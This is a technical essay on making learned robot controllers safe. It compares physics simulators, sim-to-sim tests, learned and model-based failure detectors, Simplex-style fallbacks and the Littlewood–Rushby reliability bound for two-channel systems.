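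In hardware tests, Agile But Safe's protection channel cut failures from 7 to 1 in 30 runs on ordinary floors, but only from 9 to 8 in 10 runs on Lin and colleagues' oily floor. If the runs with and without the channel are comparable, the channel failed to prevent roughly one in seven of the policy's failures on ordinary floors and eight in nine on the oily floor.

If one run in ten is on oil, the policy fails in 30 percent of all runs, and the channel's average failure rate is about 22 percent. Multiplying these rates predicts that the system fails in 6.5 percent of runs, but it actually fails in 11 percent. The samples are small and come from two laboratories, but they suggest that the ratio of actual to predicted failures is about 1.7, far below 52. The ratio is lower mainly because this policy also failed often on ordinary floors, so oily runs account for a smaller share of its failures.

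Builders with a limited budget may prefer to improve the shared simulator instead of building an independent channel. Software engineers have debated the same choice between improving one version and building several. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that several diverse versions are better than even the best single one. Popov and Strigini call Hatton's argument tentative in *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, and note that it relies partly on the gain in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

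With the invented figures, an independent channel that fails 10 percent of the time would reduce the robot's failures from 375 to 60 in 100,000 runs. To do as well with the shared channel, the builder would have to find and model enough of the missing physics to cut the share of runs it affects from 1 percent to 0.16 percent. That may be easy if most of the failures come from one known effect, such as heat, but it is much harder if they come from many rare effects that nobody has identified.

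## Whether a second simulator is independent of the first

A second simulator helps make a protection channel independent only if its errors occur in different runs from the first simulator's, so that the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula is small. Using a second simulator may look like the easiest way to get an independent channel, because several good ones are open-source.

A simulator combines a physics engine, which computes contact forces and motion, with the builder's models of the robot, its motors and the ground. The robot model specifies masses, dimensions and joint limits. Moving a robot to a different engine often leaves all these models unchanged.

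### What physics engines have in common

Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, describe the cycle that most robot simulators repeat at every time step. The engine finds which shapes touch, computes the forces between them and moves everything forward. Away from contact, the motion follows a standard equation:

M(q) · dv/dt + b(q, v) = τ

Here q is the position of the robot's body and joints, v is their velocity, M is the robot's inertia, b covers gravity and the effects of rotation, and τ is the torque from the motors. The engines differ so little in this part that Acosta, Yang and Posa assumed in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) that it was identical in the three engines they compared.

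A second engine can't reveal the effect of a hot motor, because the torque τ in the equation comes from the builder's motor model. If that model ignores heat, every engine will correctly compute the robot's motion from the wrong torque.

Engines also share code. Le Lidec and colleagues list libccd, a small library for detecting collisions, as a component of MuJoCo, Drake, Bullet and ODE, so a bug in it could affect all four. By default, Bullet, ODE, DART and PhysX compute contact forces with the same method. These details date from 2023 and may have changed.

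Two simulators with different names can also share a physics engine. *UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists the engines behind several popular training systems. Isaac Gym and its successor Isaac Lab both run on Nvidia's PhysX, while MuJoCo Playground and mjlab both run on versions of MuJoCo. A builder who trains in Isaac Gym and checks the result in Isaac Lab has changed much of the surrounding software but not the engine family.

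### How contact models differ

Engines differ most in how they compute contact. Ideal rigid contact follows three rules. Surfaces can push each other apart but can't pull, and they push only while they touch. Friction can't exceed the friction coefficient times the force pressing the surfaces together. When a contact slides, friction acts directly against the sliding. Satisfying all three at once is a hard mathematical problem, so most engines relax at least one of them:

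| Approach | Engines | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the round limit on friction with a square one | Bullet, ODE, DART, PhysX | Friction depends on direction, so a sliding box drifts sideways |
| Turn the problem into a simpler optimization | MuJoCo, Drake | Sliding objects hover slightly above the surface |
| Correct the hovering at each contact | RaiSim | Friction does not act exactly against the sliding |

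These errors can be large enough to matter. With a square limit, friction along the diagonals can be √2 times its proper maximum, or about 41 percent too high. In the simplified optimization, the hovering distance is the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed, so a shorter step reduces it. For a 5-millisecond step, a coefficient of 0.4 and a foot sliding at 1 metre per second, the distance is 0.005 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.002 metres, or 2 millimetres.

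Le Lidec and colleagues tested whether such differences affect a walking robot. They rewrote the contact methods inside one program to keep everything else the same. They then simulated Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, with a conventional planning controller. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the choice of method hardly changed the robot's speed. On bumpy ground with a coefficient of 0.3, the speeds soon diverged between methods.

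Comparing two engines is therefore most informative where the robot's feet slip. Agreement on a flat, grippy floor is little evidence of how well either one simulates a wet slope.

The engines also share a gap in how they model slipping. In all these methods, friction is proportional to the force pressing the surfaces together, and the user sets the coefficient. None of them would reproduce how grip on a film of water falls as speed rises, unless somebody added that effect.

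### Three engines compared with real impacts

Finding the errors that engines share requires comparing them with real motion, because comparing them with one another shows only where they differ. Acosta and colleagues compared engines with 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each engine, they searched for the friction, stiffness and damping values that best reproduced all the tosses.

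| Engine | Average position error, as a share of the cube's width | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° | 0.22 |

Drake, Bullet and MuJoCo all reproduced impacts with little bounce surprisingly well, but generally failed to reproduce bouncing. Drake and Bullet made the cube bounce too little, so it sometimes slid where the real cube had bounced and landed on a different face. MuJoCo's cube bounced more, but its impacts were too soft and the cube sank further into the table.

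Acosta and colleagues measured the real friction coefficient as 0.18 by tilting the surface. None of the engines worked best with that value, probably because each fitted coefficient in the friction column also compensates for other errors in the engine. If someone moves a robot from Bullet to Drake and keeps a friction range of 0.4 to 1.1, that range may therefore represent different real floors.

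All three engines failed to simulate some of the same tosses accurately. These tosses often involved a sliding impact on an edge or corner, but Acosta and colleagues found no property that clearly separated them from the rest. This resembles Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that separately written programs fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone.

The second test used 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Acosta and colleagues started the Drake and MuJoCo simulations just before landing, applied the torques measured on the real robot, and compared the next 50 milliseconds. They left out Bullet because it had no built-in way to represent the inertia of Cassie's motors and gears. Both simulators predicted the vertical motion well. The remaining error came largely from differences between the real robot and the model of it, possibly in spring stiffness and joint damping.

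When Cassie landed on the rear of its feet, the simulated robots in Drake and MuJoCo both twisted more than the real one did, probably because both engines apply contact forces at single points, which can't resist twisting, while a real foot touches the ground over an area. The two engines computed contact forces in quite different ways at the time, but both had the same error, so running a policy in both would not have revealed it.

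The ranking of the engines is now mostly out of date. According to Le Lidec and colleagues, Drake has since gained a contact solver with the same basic formulation as MuJoCo's, so the two engines, which were fairly different in 2021, may be more alike today. Acosta and colleagues also tried Isaac Gym, but it was inaccurate on their data because users could not adjust its contact softness at the time.

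More recent work also suggests that the robot description matters. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) fitted a simulator to recordings of real robots moving their legs in the air. They adjusted the inertia, damping, friction and position offset of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot, for a total of 49 numbers on a robot with 12 joints. Policies trained with these values worked on real robots without any randomization of the joint dynamics, although the training still varied ground friction and terrain. If wrong joint values cause much of the difference between simulation and reality, a second engine that loads the same values will reproduce that part of the difference.

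If a robot description gives a wrong mass, every engine that loads the file uses that wrong mass. The description has the same role as the specification in the experiment with coding agents, where many programs contained the same mistake.

### One policy trained in several engines

Builders can also train a policy in several engines at once. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *PolySim*, training the Unitree G1 humanoid to copy recorded human movements in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis. They argue that domain randomization within one engine covers only physics close to that engine's own, while several engines cover a wider range.

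Their mathematical case starts from a limit on how misleading a simulator can be:

G ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · L · Δ

G is the largest difference between a policy's score in the simulator and its score in reality, over all the policies considered. Δ is the largest distance between the simulator's next state and the real one, over all states and actions. L measures how strongly the score depends on the state, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The first factor accounts for small errors building up over many steps, and is 99 when γ = 0.99.

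Lei and colleagues show that the limit is lower for a mixture of engines than for any single engine, provided that some mixture is closer to reality than the best engine alone. Whether this is true depends on which situations each engine gets wrong. Suppose engine A misplaces a foot by 4 millimetres when the foot slips and by 1 millimetre when it lands hard, while engine B misplaces it by 1 millimetre when it slips and by 4 when it lands hard. Each engine's largest error is 4 millimetres. Training divided equally between them has an average error of 2.5 millimetres in both situations, so Δ falls from 4 to 2.5. But if both engines are wrong by 4 millimetres when the motors are hot, every mixture is also wrong by 4 millimetres.

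For a predictable robot, this is true even if one engine places the foot too far forward and the other too far back. Each training example comes from one engine or the other, never from their average. A policy that copes with both errors may also cope with the real foot position between them, but the formula doesn't measure that benefit. The proof also uses the best possible mixture, which a builder can't identify without knowing the real physics.

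To test the idea, Lei and colleagues ran their policies in MuJoCo, which they had not used in training. They counted an attempt at one of the 14 movements as a failure if the robot's body strayed from the recorded movement by more than half a metre on average. None of these policies was trained with domain randomization.

| Training engines | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|
| Isaac Sim | 3.6% |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 10.0% |
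| Genesis | 12.1% |
| Isaac Gym | 50.0% |
| Isaac Sim, Isaac Gym and Genesis | 56.4% |

The paper's headline gain of 52.8 percent is the difference in percentage points from Isaac Sim, the weakest engine tested. The gain over Isaac Gym is 6.4 points, slightly less than one more movement out of 14. Adding an engine doesn't always help, since Isaac Sim and Genesis together did slightly worse than Genesis alone.

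The mixture of engines looks better than domain randomization, but the comparison covered only one movement. Policies trained with randomized parameters in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded in 10 percent of attempts in MuJoCo, while the policy trained in all three engines without randomization always succeeded.

The results also show that simulators built on the same engine can behave very differently. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both run on PhysX, yet the policy trained in Isaac Gym succeeded in only 32 percent of attempts in Isaac Sim, compared with 50 percent in MuJoCo. Versions and settings can evidently change a simulated robot's behaviour more than the choice of engine does. Two simulators can therefore produce very different results and still omit the same physical effects, so a large difference in results does not prove that they are independent.

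Lei and colleagues then ran policies trained in several engines, this time with domain randomization added, on a real G1. They report that all of them worked, but give no success rates and no results for a policy trained in one engine. The hardware test shows that the method can produce a working policy, but not that the policy worked because of the extra engines. Each training step takes 5.0 seconds, slightly longer than the 4.7 seconds for Genesis alone, the slowest engine. Isaac Gym alone takes 2.1 seconds.

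### What a sim-to-sim test shows

A more common use of a second engine is the sim-to-sim test, in which the builder trains a policy in one simulator and runs it in another before trying it on hardware. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (*Booster Lab*, 2026) made this a routine step for the Booster T1 humanoid. They trained walking and running policies in Isaac Lab, replayed them in MuJoCo, and then ran them in a third simulator, Webots, with the robot model and software interface intended for the real robot. The real T1 walked, ran at up to 2 metres per second and recovered from the impact of a swinging 10-kilogram ball.

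A pass in MuJoCo is good evidence that the policy doesn't depend on a quirk in how PhysX computes contact. The Webots run can also catch mistakes such as joints listed in the wrong order or angles in the wrong units. These checks take little effort, and a failure at this stage doesn't break a robot.

Chen and colleagues describe MuJoCo as an independent dynamics engine. This is fair for its contact calculations but not for the robot model. They measured how the torque of the real motors falls with speed, calculated the inertia of the motors' rotors and put the results into one adapted model, which they used for both training and validation. This improves the model, but any error left in it is present in both simulators. For example, the model limits the knee's torque to 60 newton metres. If the real knee could deliver only 45 when hot, the policy might pass in both simulators but fall on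 a long walk.

A failed sim-to-sim test is also ambiguous, because the error may be in the second simulator. MuJoCo had the largest errors in the cube tosses, so a policy that failed there on a bouncing contact might still have worked on the real robot. The builder has to find out why the results differ before changing the policy. If the builder retrains the policy until it passes in MuJoCo, MuJoCo is in effect another training simulator and no longer a held-out test.

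Sim-to-sim tests usually cover only the policy, but when the robot falls in the second simulator, the builder can also check whether the novelty detector raised the alarm and whether the fallback would have prevented the fall. This check covers differences in how the two simulators model contact, but not a motor effect missing from both.

### Pairs of simulators in driving tests

Researchers who test self-driving software have studied more directly what agreement between two simulators means. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) combines BeamNG, in which vehicles can deform, with the Udacity simulator, in which they are rigid, as a pair called digital siblings. The aim was to predict failures in a more faithful simulation of the Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale electric car.

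They tested three neural networks that keep a car in its lane, each in one version trained on simulator images and another trained on images processed to look real. A search program generated winding roads for each simulator, and the researchers ran every road in both. They grouped the roads by number of turns and sharpest curve, and calculated how often the car left its lane in each group. The predicted failure probability was the product of the two results:

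p = p_BeamNG · p_Udacity

If a car failed on 80 percent of a group's roads in BeamNG and 50 percent in Udacity, the prediction was 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent. If it never failed in one simulator, the prediction was zero, whatever happened in the other.

In four of the six cases, the combined prediction correlated better with failures in the Donkey Car simulation than either simulator did alone. For the network Dave-2, trained on simulator images, the combined correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity. In one case the combination did worse than both. Biagiola and colleagues also tried to predict failures from how far the car strayed from the lane's centre, but BeamNG alone correlated better than the pair in all six of those cases. Using the pair mainly helped by protecting against choosing the worse simulator.

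Multiplying the probabilities suits their purpose. Test-track time is expensive, so they wanted to report only failures that were likely to be real, which is why they call the rule conservative. For a robot's protection channel, it would be the less cautious choice, because it dismisses any failure that occurs in only one simulator. A builder who worries about missed failures should investigate any failure that appears in either simulator.

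The reference in this study, Donkey Car, was also a simulator, so the study could not have detected an effect missing from all three simulators. Earlier work did find that steering commands in the Donkey Car simulation closely matched those on the real scale car, which is reassuring. Donkey Car and Udacity were both built with the Unity game engine, but BeamNG predicted the Donkey Car failures better than Udacity did in five of the six cases. This is further evidence that simulators built on the same software do not reliably behave alike.

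*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) makes the comparison part of the search. Its program, MultiSim, creates new roads by combining and altering earlier ones, then runs each in two simulators. It favours roads that differ in shape from earlier ones and on which the car strays far from the lane's centre in both simulators, with similar results. The researchers then ran a sample of the failing roads five times each in a third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if the car failed every time.

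On average, 70 percent of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65 percent for digital siblings and 47 percent for a search in one simulator. The comparison with a single simulator favours MultiSim because its failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more to count as valid, while failures from a single simulator had to recur in two.

The results also depended heavily on the pair of simulators and the driving network. BeamNG and Donkey reached 99 percent for DAVE-2 but only about 26 percent for TCP. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the Udacity car, which served as the check for this pair, steers less sharply than the other two. Such a car will leave the lane on many difficult roads, which could make the other simulators' failures look more valid than they are.

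They also trained a classifier to predict from a road's shape whether two simulators would give different results. For DAVE-2, the training data were 580 roads with matching results and 572 with different ones. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 for the three networks. MultiSim then skipped any road with a predicted chance of disagreement above 70 percent. The average number of valid failures per search rose from 4.1 to 8.3 for TCP but barely changed for the other two networks.

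Most of the predicted disagreements lay between roads the car handled safely and roads on which it failed. This is plausible, because a small difference in physics matters most when the car is close to the edge of its lane. Such a difference would similarly matter more for a robot near the boundary of its safe set.

Skipping these cases saves time when searching for defects in the driving software. Someone searching for errors in the simulators should look for them instead, because if two simulators give consistently different results for the same test, at least one must be wrong. Sorokin and colleagues searched for such cases to collect training data for the classifier. A robot builder could do the same and then try the most informative cases on hardware.

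### Which errors a second engine removes

A second engine can reveal that a policy relies on one way of computing slips and impacts, and it can reveal mistakes in the surrounding software. It does not reveal errors in a robot description copied from the first engine, or the effects of physics that neither engine models, such as motor heat or falling battery voltage. How much it helps depends on which kind of error causes most of the robot's failures.

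The invented figures from the probability calculation can illustrate the size of the effect. Each engine is badly wrong in 1 percent of runs, and any part trained in it fails in half of those runs and in one in 1,000 of the others. The policy is trained in engine A, and the detector and fallback are trained in engine B. The engines share some of their errors, and the rest occur independently in each engine.

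| Share of each engine's errors that both have | System failures in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 375 |
| 80% | 301 |
| 50% | 190 |
| 20% | 79 |
| 0% | 6 |

A second simulator prevents roughly the share of failures caused by errors that the two simulators don't have in common. If four fifths of the bad runs come from errors in heat, wear and joint values that both simulators share, adding the second prevents only about a fifth of the failures.

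The builder could instead train all three parts in both engines. Suppose the common share is 50 percent and each part learns to handle everything that at least one engine gets right. Then only the common errors remain, and the system fails 188 times in 100,000 runs, almost the same as with separate engines. If the parts still fail 10 percent of the time when only one engine is right, the system fails about 207 times.

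The two arrangements differ more in how often the fallback has to act. If mixed training works perfectly, the policy fails in 0.35 percent of runs instead of 0.6 percent. With separate engines, the policy keeps all of engine A's errors, but the protection channel doesn't depend on mixed training working. PolySim gives some reason for caution about mixed training, since a policy trained in three engines still failed in 44 percent of attempts in a fourth.

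Many detectors learn what is normal from runs of the finished policy, so training them in a separate engine B requires the policy to work there too. A policy like the one trained in Isaac Sim, which succeeded in less than 4 percent of attempts in MuJoCo, would provide very few normal runs there. Training the policy in both engines solves this problem but gives up much of the separation.

The detector also has to stay accurate when the physics engine changes. Yu and Liu's detectors, trained in Genesis and run in MuJoCo, missed more anomalies and raised more false alarms on rough ground than on flat ground. Le Lidec and colleagues also found the largest differences between contact methods on rough, slippery ground.

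Some protection channels don't need normal runs. The humanoid monitor of Feng and colleagues predicts whether the balancing policy can recover from the current state, so training it requires many starting states but not a working walking policy. A builder could train both the balancing policy and its monitor in a second engine, with a different motor model and a robot description based on separate measurements. The new measurements may matter more than the new engine, because they can correct errors that every engine would otherwise repeat.

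## Detectors and fallbacks built without the training simulator

A builder can also base the detector and fallback on data, a model or a physical principle that does not share the training simulator's assumptions. These independent sources have their own assumptions, but they are often fewer and easier to check. Both parts need such a source, because replacing only the detector or only the fallback prevented just a third of the failures in the earlier calculation.

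### Checking what the robot did

The simplest detector compares a command with its result. If a robot running at 3 m/s receives a command to brake at 3 m/s², it should lose 0.6 m/s in the first 0.2 seconds. On an oily floor with a friction coefficient of 0.1, it loses at most 0.2 m/s. The shortfall is at least 0.4 m/s, so a detector that tolerates 0.3 m/s raises the alarm. This check needs no model of friction, payload or motors, and it costs little more than a speed sensor.

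Many legged robots, however, estimate their speed from the movement of their joints, assuming that a planted foot stays still. When the foot slides on oil, the estimate is wrong. Estimating speed with a camera or LiDAR that tracks the surroundings avoids this problem.

The alarm also comes only after the robot starts to brake, and from 3 m/s the robot needs 4.59 m to stop on that floor. A short brake test in open space would give an earlier warning, but not if the oil lies just before the obstacle, as in Lin and colleagues' maze.

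An outcome check can also miss a weakness that the controller compensates for. In the earlier example of a hot robot that seemed to carry a payload, the controller commanded more force and reached its target acceleration. A limit on motor temperature would catch that case, again without a model of the robot's motion.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an aircraft incident that shows why it matters which outcome a monitor checks. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer gave correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby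 argue that a monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem early in the flight, whatever the cause.

### Sentinel and the vision-language model

Some failures, such as an arm putting an object in the wrong place, can't be detected by checking a single number. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) combines two detectors for such cases in a system called Sentinel. The paper's policies learned from demonstrations. They plan several actions ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap.

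Sentinel's consistency check samples many plans each time and measures how much their overlapping parts differ. It adds up these differences during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold that 95 percent of successful runs stay below. The other detector is a vision-language model, a network trained on many images and much text. It takes as input a description of the task, the time limit and the camera images so far, and outputs whether the robot is failing.

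The researchers tested Sentinel on a real wheeled robot that had to push a chair, using ten failed and ten successful runs:

| Detector | Failures caught | Successful runs without a false alarm | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9.6 s |

Together, the two detectors caught every failure, but this is weak evidence that they have different weaknesses. The consistency check missed two failures and the model missed one. If their misses were independent, there would still be an 80 percent chance that the model caught both failures the consistency check missed.

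The simulated tests are more informative. When the policy failed by steadily doing the wrong thing, the consistency check alone caught 44 percent of failures. Adding the vision-language model increased that to 93 percent but raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. When the policy behaved erratically in a box-closing task, the consistency check caught 99 percent of failures and the vision-language model caught 77 percent.

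The two detectors also differ in how much they depend on the policy. The consistency check needs no simulator, but it looks only at the policy's plans. If a policy learned in simulation that every floor has good grip, it may repeatedly make the same bad plan, and the check would not flag it. The vision-language model doesn't have that error. It did better on real images than on simulated ones, and Agia and colleagues suggest this may be because real images are closer to its training data.

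But a camera can't show that a motor is hot, and GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. That delay is acceptable for a stalled arm, but a humanoid can fall in about a second. The tests also changed the size and position of objects, not the physics, so they are only indirect evidence about missing physics.

### Detectors trained on real runs

Later monitors replace the general-purpose model with one trained on robot recordings. For *RoboMonitor* (2026), Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues at Siemens first trained a network on 25 hours of recordings from 12 tasks, partly by having it predict how the scene would change after each command. They then trained it on 52 labelled runs to recognise the current phase of a task, failures and completion. In operation it receives only the instruction and the camera images, so it doesn't depend on the policy's internals.

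A real two-armed robot with this monitor completed 35 of 40 attempts to pack reels, and the monitor never triggered a needless recovery. Failures were still the hardest for it to detect. Its average precision on them, a score that reaches 100 percent when every failure ranks above every normal moment, was 46 percent with 52 labelled runs and 72 percent with 100 runs. One of the four labelled tasks came from the simulator Isaac Sim, so the monitor is mostly but not entirely free of simulated data.

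Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, trained a monitor for each of three real tasks on both successful and failed runs. Nobody had to mark the moment when a run went wrong, because the training target simply rises from 0 at the start of a failed run to 1 at its end. One part of the monitor estimates the risk from the current image, and another predicts the risk after the policy's next actions. They ran the other detectors on the same recorded runs. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm, so guessing would score 50 percent:

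| Task | Sentinel's consistency check | Römer and colleagues' detector | Classifier on the policy's internal features | ReAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding cloth | 61% | 51% | 69% | 71% |
| Stacking plates | 72% | 76% | 89% | 90% |
| Picking cubes | 55% | 80% | 68% | 80% |

The consistency check did much worse here than on the chair, although Liu and colleagues did not test it together with a vision-language model. The classifier, which also learned from failed runs, nearly matched ReAP on two tasks. Much of the advantage may therefore come from examples of real failures.

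ReAP is also fast. Its image check takes about 10 milliseconds, and predicting the result of the next actions adds about 14 milliseconds to the policy's own computing time. The main difficulty is collecting failures, which is practical when an arm drops a cube but much less so when a humanoid falls down stairs. A detector trained on real failures also learns only the kinds that happened during data collection, and Mahato and Ren's probe lost most of its advantage when the disturbance changed.

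### The Simplex architecture and its assumptions

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha introduced for control systems, uses a simple backup controller instead of a learned fallback. The backup takes over when a monitor detects that the system is about to leave the backup's safe set. Engineers have to verify only the backup and the switch, not the complex controller that normally runs the system.

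*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such a proof requires. The system must start in the safe set, and from every state in that set the backup must have an action that keeps the system inside it. The check that approves actions must never approve an unsafe one. The proof also assumes that the brakes work when commanded, that the sensors work and, in the paper's version for cars, that obstacles stand still.

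The assumption about the brakes matters most for missing physics. As in the earlier braking example, a safe speed calculated for a dry surface is too high on ice, even though the proof is correct for the dry surface.

A simple backup still lacks much of the main system's functionality. The earlier Perception Simplex, on which Bansal and colleagues build, detects obstacles by geometry instead of a learned network, so gaps in a driving policy's training data cannot affect the calculation. It guarantees detection when an obstacle at distance x has a height of at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Its fallback is to brake to a stop.

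Perception Simplex can stop a car needlessly. In the CARLA driving simulator, the researchers made a learned driving system overlook a parked obstacle. On its own, the learned system crashed in all ten runs when the obstacle was in the car's lane, and Perception Simplex prevented every crash. But Perception Simplex also braked when the obstacle was in the next lane, and the car finished only one run in ten.

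Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are, so that when an obstacle is in the next lane, it only releases the throttle. With this design, the car finished seven runs in ten without a collision. In another simulator, nuPlan, the safety layer instead gave the planner the obstacle's position, and the car drove round it in 29 of 39 runs.

Letting a verified layer use unverified information is risky, so Bansal and colleagues derive a rule that the layer may use a learned output only if no data passes, directly or indirectly, between the component that produces it and the component the layer protects against. This would rule out Agile But Safe's use of one network to supply obstacle distances to the policy, the alarm and the recovery. If lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, Synergistic Simplex can be less safe than Perception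 Simplex, though no worse than having no safety layer.

The rule covers data that components exchange while the car drives, but not their training data. In the CARLA test, one network, TransFuser++, produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections. These outputs count as independent because neither feeds the other, but a gap in the network's training could affect both. A builder applying the rule to a robot would also have to treat the training simulator as a shared input. All the tests of Synergistic Simplex took place in simulators, so they show that its logic works but not that its assumptions hold on a road.

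### Recovery from a simple model

A legged robot often can't just brake, so a simple fallback needs some model of balance. A common one treats the robot as a single mass at constant height h above the ground, supported by a leg with no weight. If the mass moves at speed v, the robot comes to rest above its foot when it steps this far ahead:

d = v · √(h/g)

For a humanoid with its centre of mass at 0.7 m, moving at 1 m/s, the formula gives a distance of 0.27 m. It contains neither mass nor motor strength, so a wrong payload affects the result only by changing h. The step works only if the motors can swing the leg forward in time and the foot doesn't slip. To prevent slipping, the friction coefficient must be at least d/h, which is 0.38 here. A coefficient of 0.1 is enough only at speeds below about 0.26 m/s.

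*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes a Google system that let a four-legged robot practise on hardware. A recovery policy took over when the body was too low or tilted too far, and an approximate model of the robot's motion predicted when it was safe to hand control back. The team set the initial height and tilt limits so that the feet stayed where the robot could still recover, then adjusted the limits on the real robot while it moved at random.

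The robot learned an efficient gait and a narrow "catwalk" gait without falling, and fell four times while learning to balance on two legs. Use of the recovery policy dropped from 20 percent to almost zero for the efficient gait, but only from 82.5 to 67.5 percent for the two-legged balance, so the robot still relied heavily on the fallback there. This is good evidence for limits tuned on hardware, but weaker evidence for a fallback without learning, because the recovery policy was partly learned. The theoretical analysis also ignored uncertainty in the model.

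### A safety layer from six minutes of walking

A builder can also start with a very simple model and learn its errors from the real robot. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, did this for a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to avoid obstacles and people. They criticise Agile But Safe because its learned fallback is as unpredictable as the policy outside their training conditions. Their own model treats the robot as a point that follows velocity commands imperfectly:

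x_(k+1) = x_k + Δt · (u_k + d_k)

Here x is the robot's position and heading, u the commanded velocity, Δt the length of a step and d the error. A network learns to predict the likely values of d from the last four positions and commands. Training required about six minutes of real walking for each of two controllers, one supplied by Unitree and one the team had trained in Isaac Lab.

The safety layer first corrects the command for the expected error. It then changes the command as little as possible so that

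E[h(x_(k+1))] ≥ α · h(x_k)

where h is positive while the robot is clear of obstacles and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.9, for example, the expected value of h can drop by at most 10 percent in one step. The layer sets α from the size of the recorded errors and the risk the user accepts. In hardware tests, a filter without the learned error either hit the obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach the goal, while SHIELD got past safely. The robot also avoided pedestrians outdoors.

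SHIELD's motion model leaves out the simulator's masses, motors and contact forces. The six minutes of logs reflect any physics that affected the robot during that time, including effects no one has identified. But six minutes is too short to capture the overheating that Ségas and colleagues saw after 19 minutes, and the network can learn how the robot moves on an oily floor only if the logs include one. The layer also updates its estimate of the errors only about every 1.2 seconds, which is slow for a sudden slip.

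SHIELD also depends on the learned walking policy, because it adjusts only the commands that the policy has to carry out. If the policy can't stay upright with weak motors, no velocity command will prevent a fall. Lin and colleagues' oil test is more encouraging, since a recovery policy trained in simulation avoided most collisions once it received better commands. A layer like SHIELD can therefore correct bad timing and bad commands.

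### Braking, cutting power and robots that must balance

The simplest fallback is to stop. Many industrial arms have brakes that spring shut when the power goes off, so cutting power locks the joints without any software. This relies on almost no assumptions about friction, payload or motor temperature, but stopping has to be safe. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an arm that stopped would have left the pan of wax on the hotplate.

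Cutting power to a standing biped makes it fall, because its motors stop correcting its balance and its knees buckle. If a 40 kg robot's centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 200 joules, and the robot may land on somebody.

Locking the joints helps only while the centre of mass is above the feet. If it is 0.7 m high and 1 cm beyond the edge of a foot, the overhang grows to 10 cm in about 0.8 seconds under the simple balance model. A controlled fall like SafeFall's is gentler, but it depends on another learned policy.

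Another option is to lower the robot while its motors still work. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A kneeling robot doesn't fall as far if it later loses power. Kneeling still requires a working controller, so the robot needs to do it early.

Existing safety standards don't cover industrial robots that have to balance, so ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, received a proposal for a new one. The standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, and the one for industrial robots doesn't deal with the risks of moving around. In June 2025, ISS's *ISO/WD 25785-1*, an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue, listed the new standard as a working draft. ISO now lists ISO 25785-1 as a committee draft under review, so it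 isn't yet a published standard.

A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to the German standards body DIN's entry for *prEN ISO 25785-1*. The European version does not cover hazards from severe conditions such as extreme climates and freezers, where a builder might well expect unfamiliar physics. A separate international standard for legged robots tests performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles. Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, describes it as the first of its kind.

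### The Littlewood–Rushby bound

A simple protection channel can also sometimes let engineers put a limit on joint failures without measuring how strongly the failures are linked. Littlewood and Rushby developed this argument from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly call it free of faults. The plant also has a much simpler hard-wired protection system, and either system can shut down the reactor.

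The argument uses two probabilities. The first, p, is the probability that the complex part, here the robot's policy, fails in a randomly chosen run. The second, q, is the probability that the protection channel is imperfect, meaning that it would fail in at least one situation it could meet in use.

The robot can fail only if the policy fails and the channel is imperfect, because a perfect channel would save it. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect channel fails every time the policy does. This gives

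P(system fails) ≤ P(policy fails and channel is imperfect)

Whether the channel has a flaw is settled before the run begins. If p is known, learning that the channel has a flaw doesn't change the chance that the policy fails in this run. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(system fails) ≤ p · q

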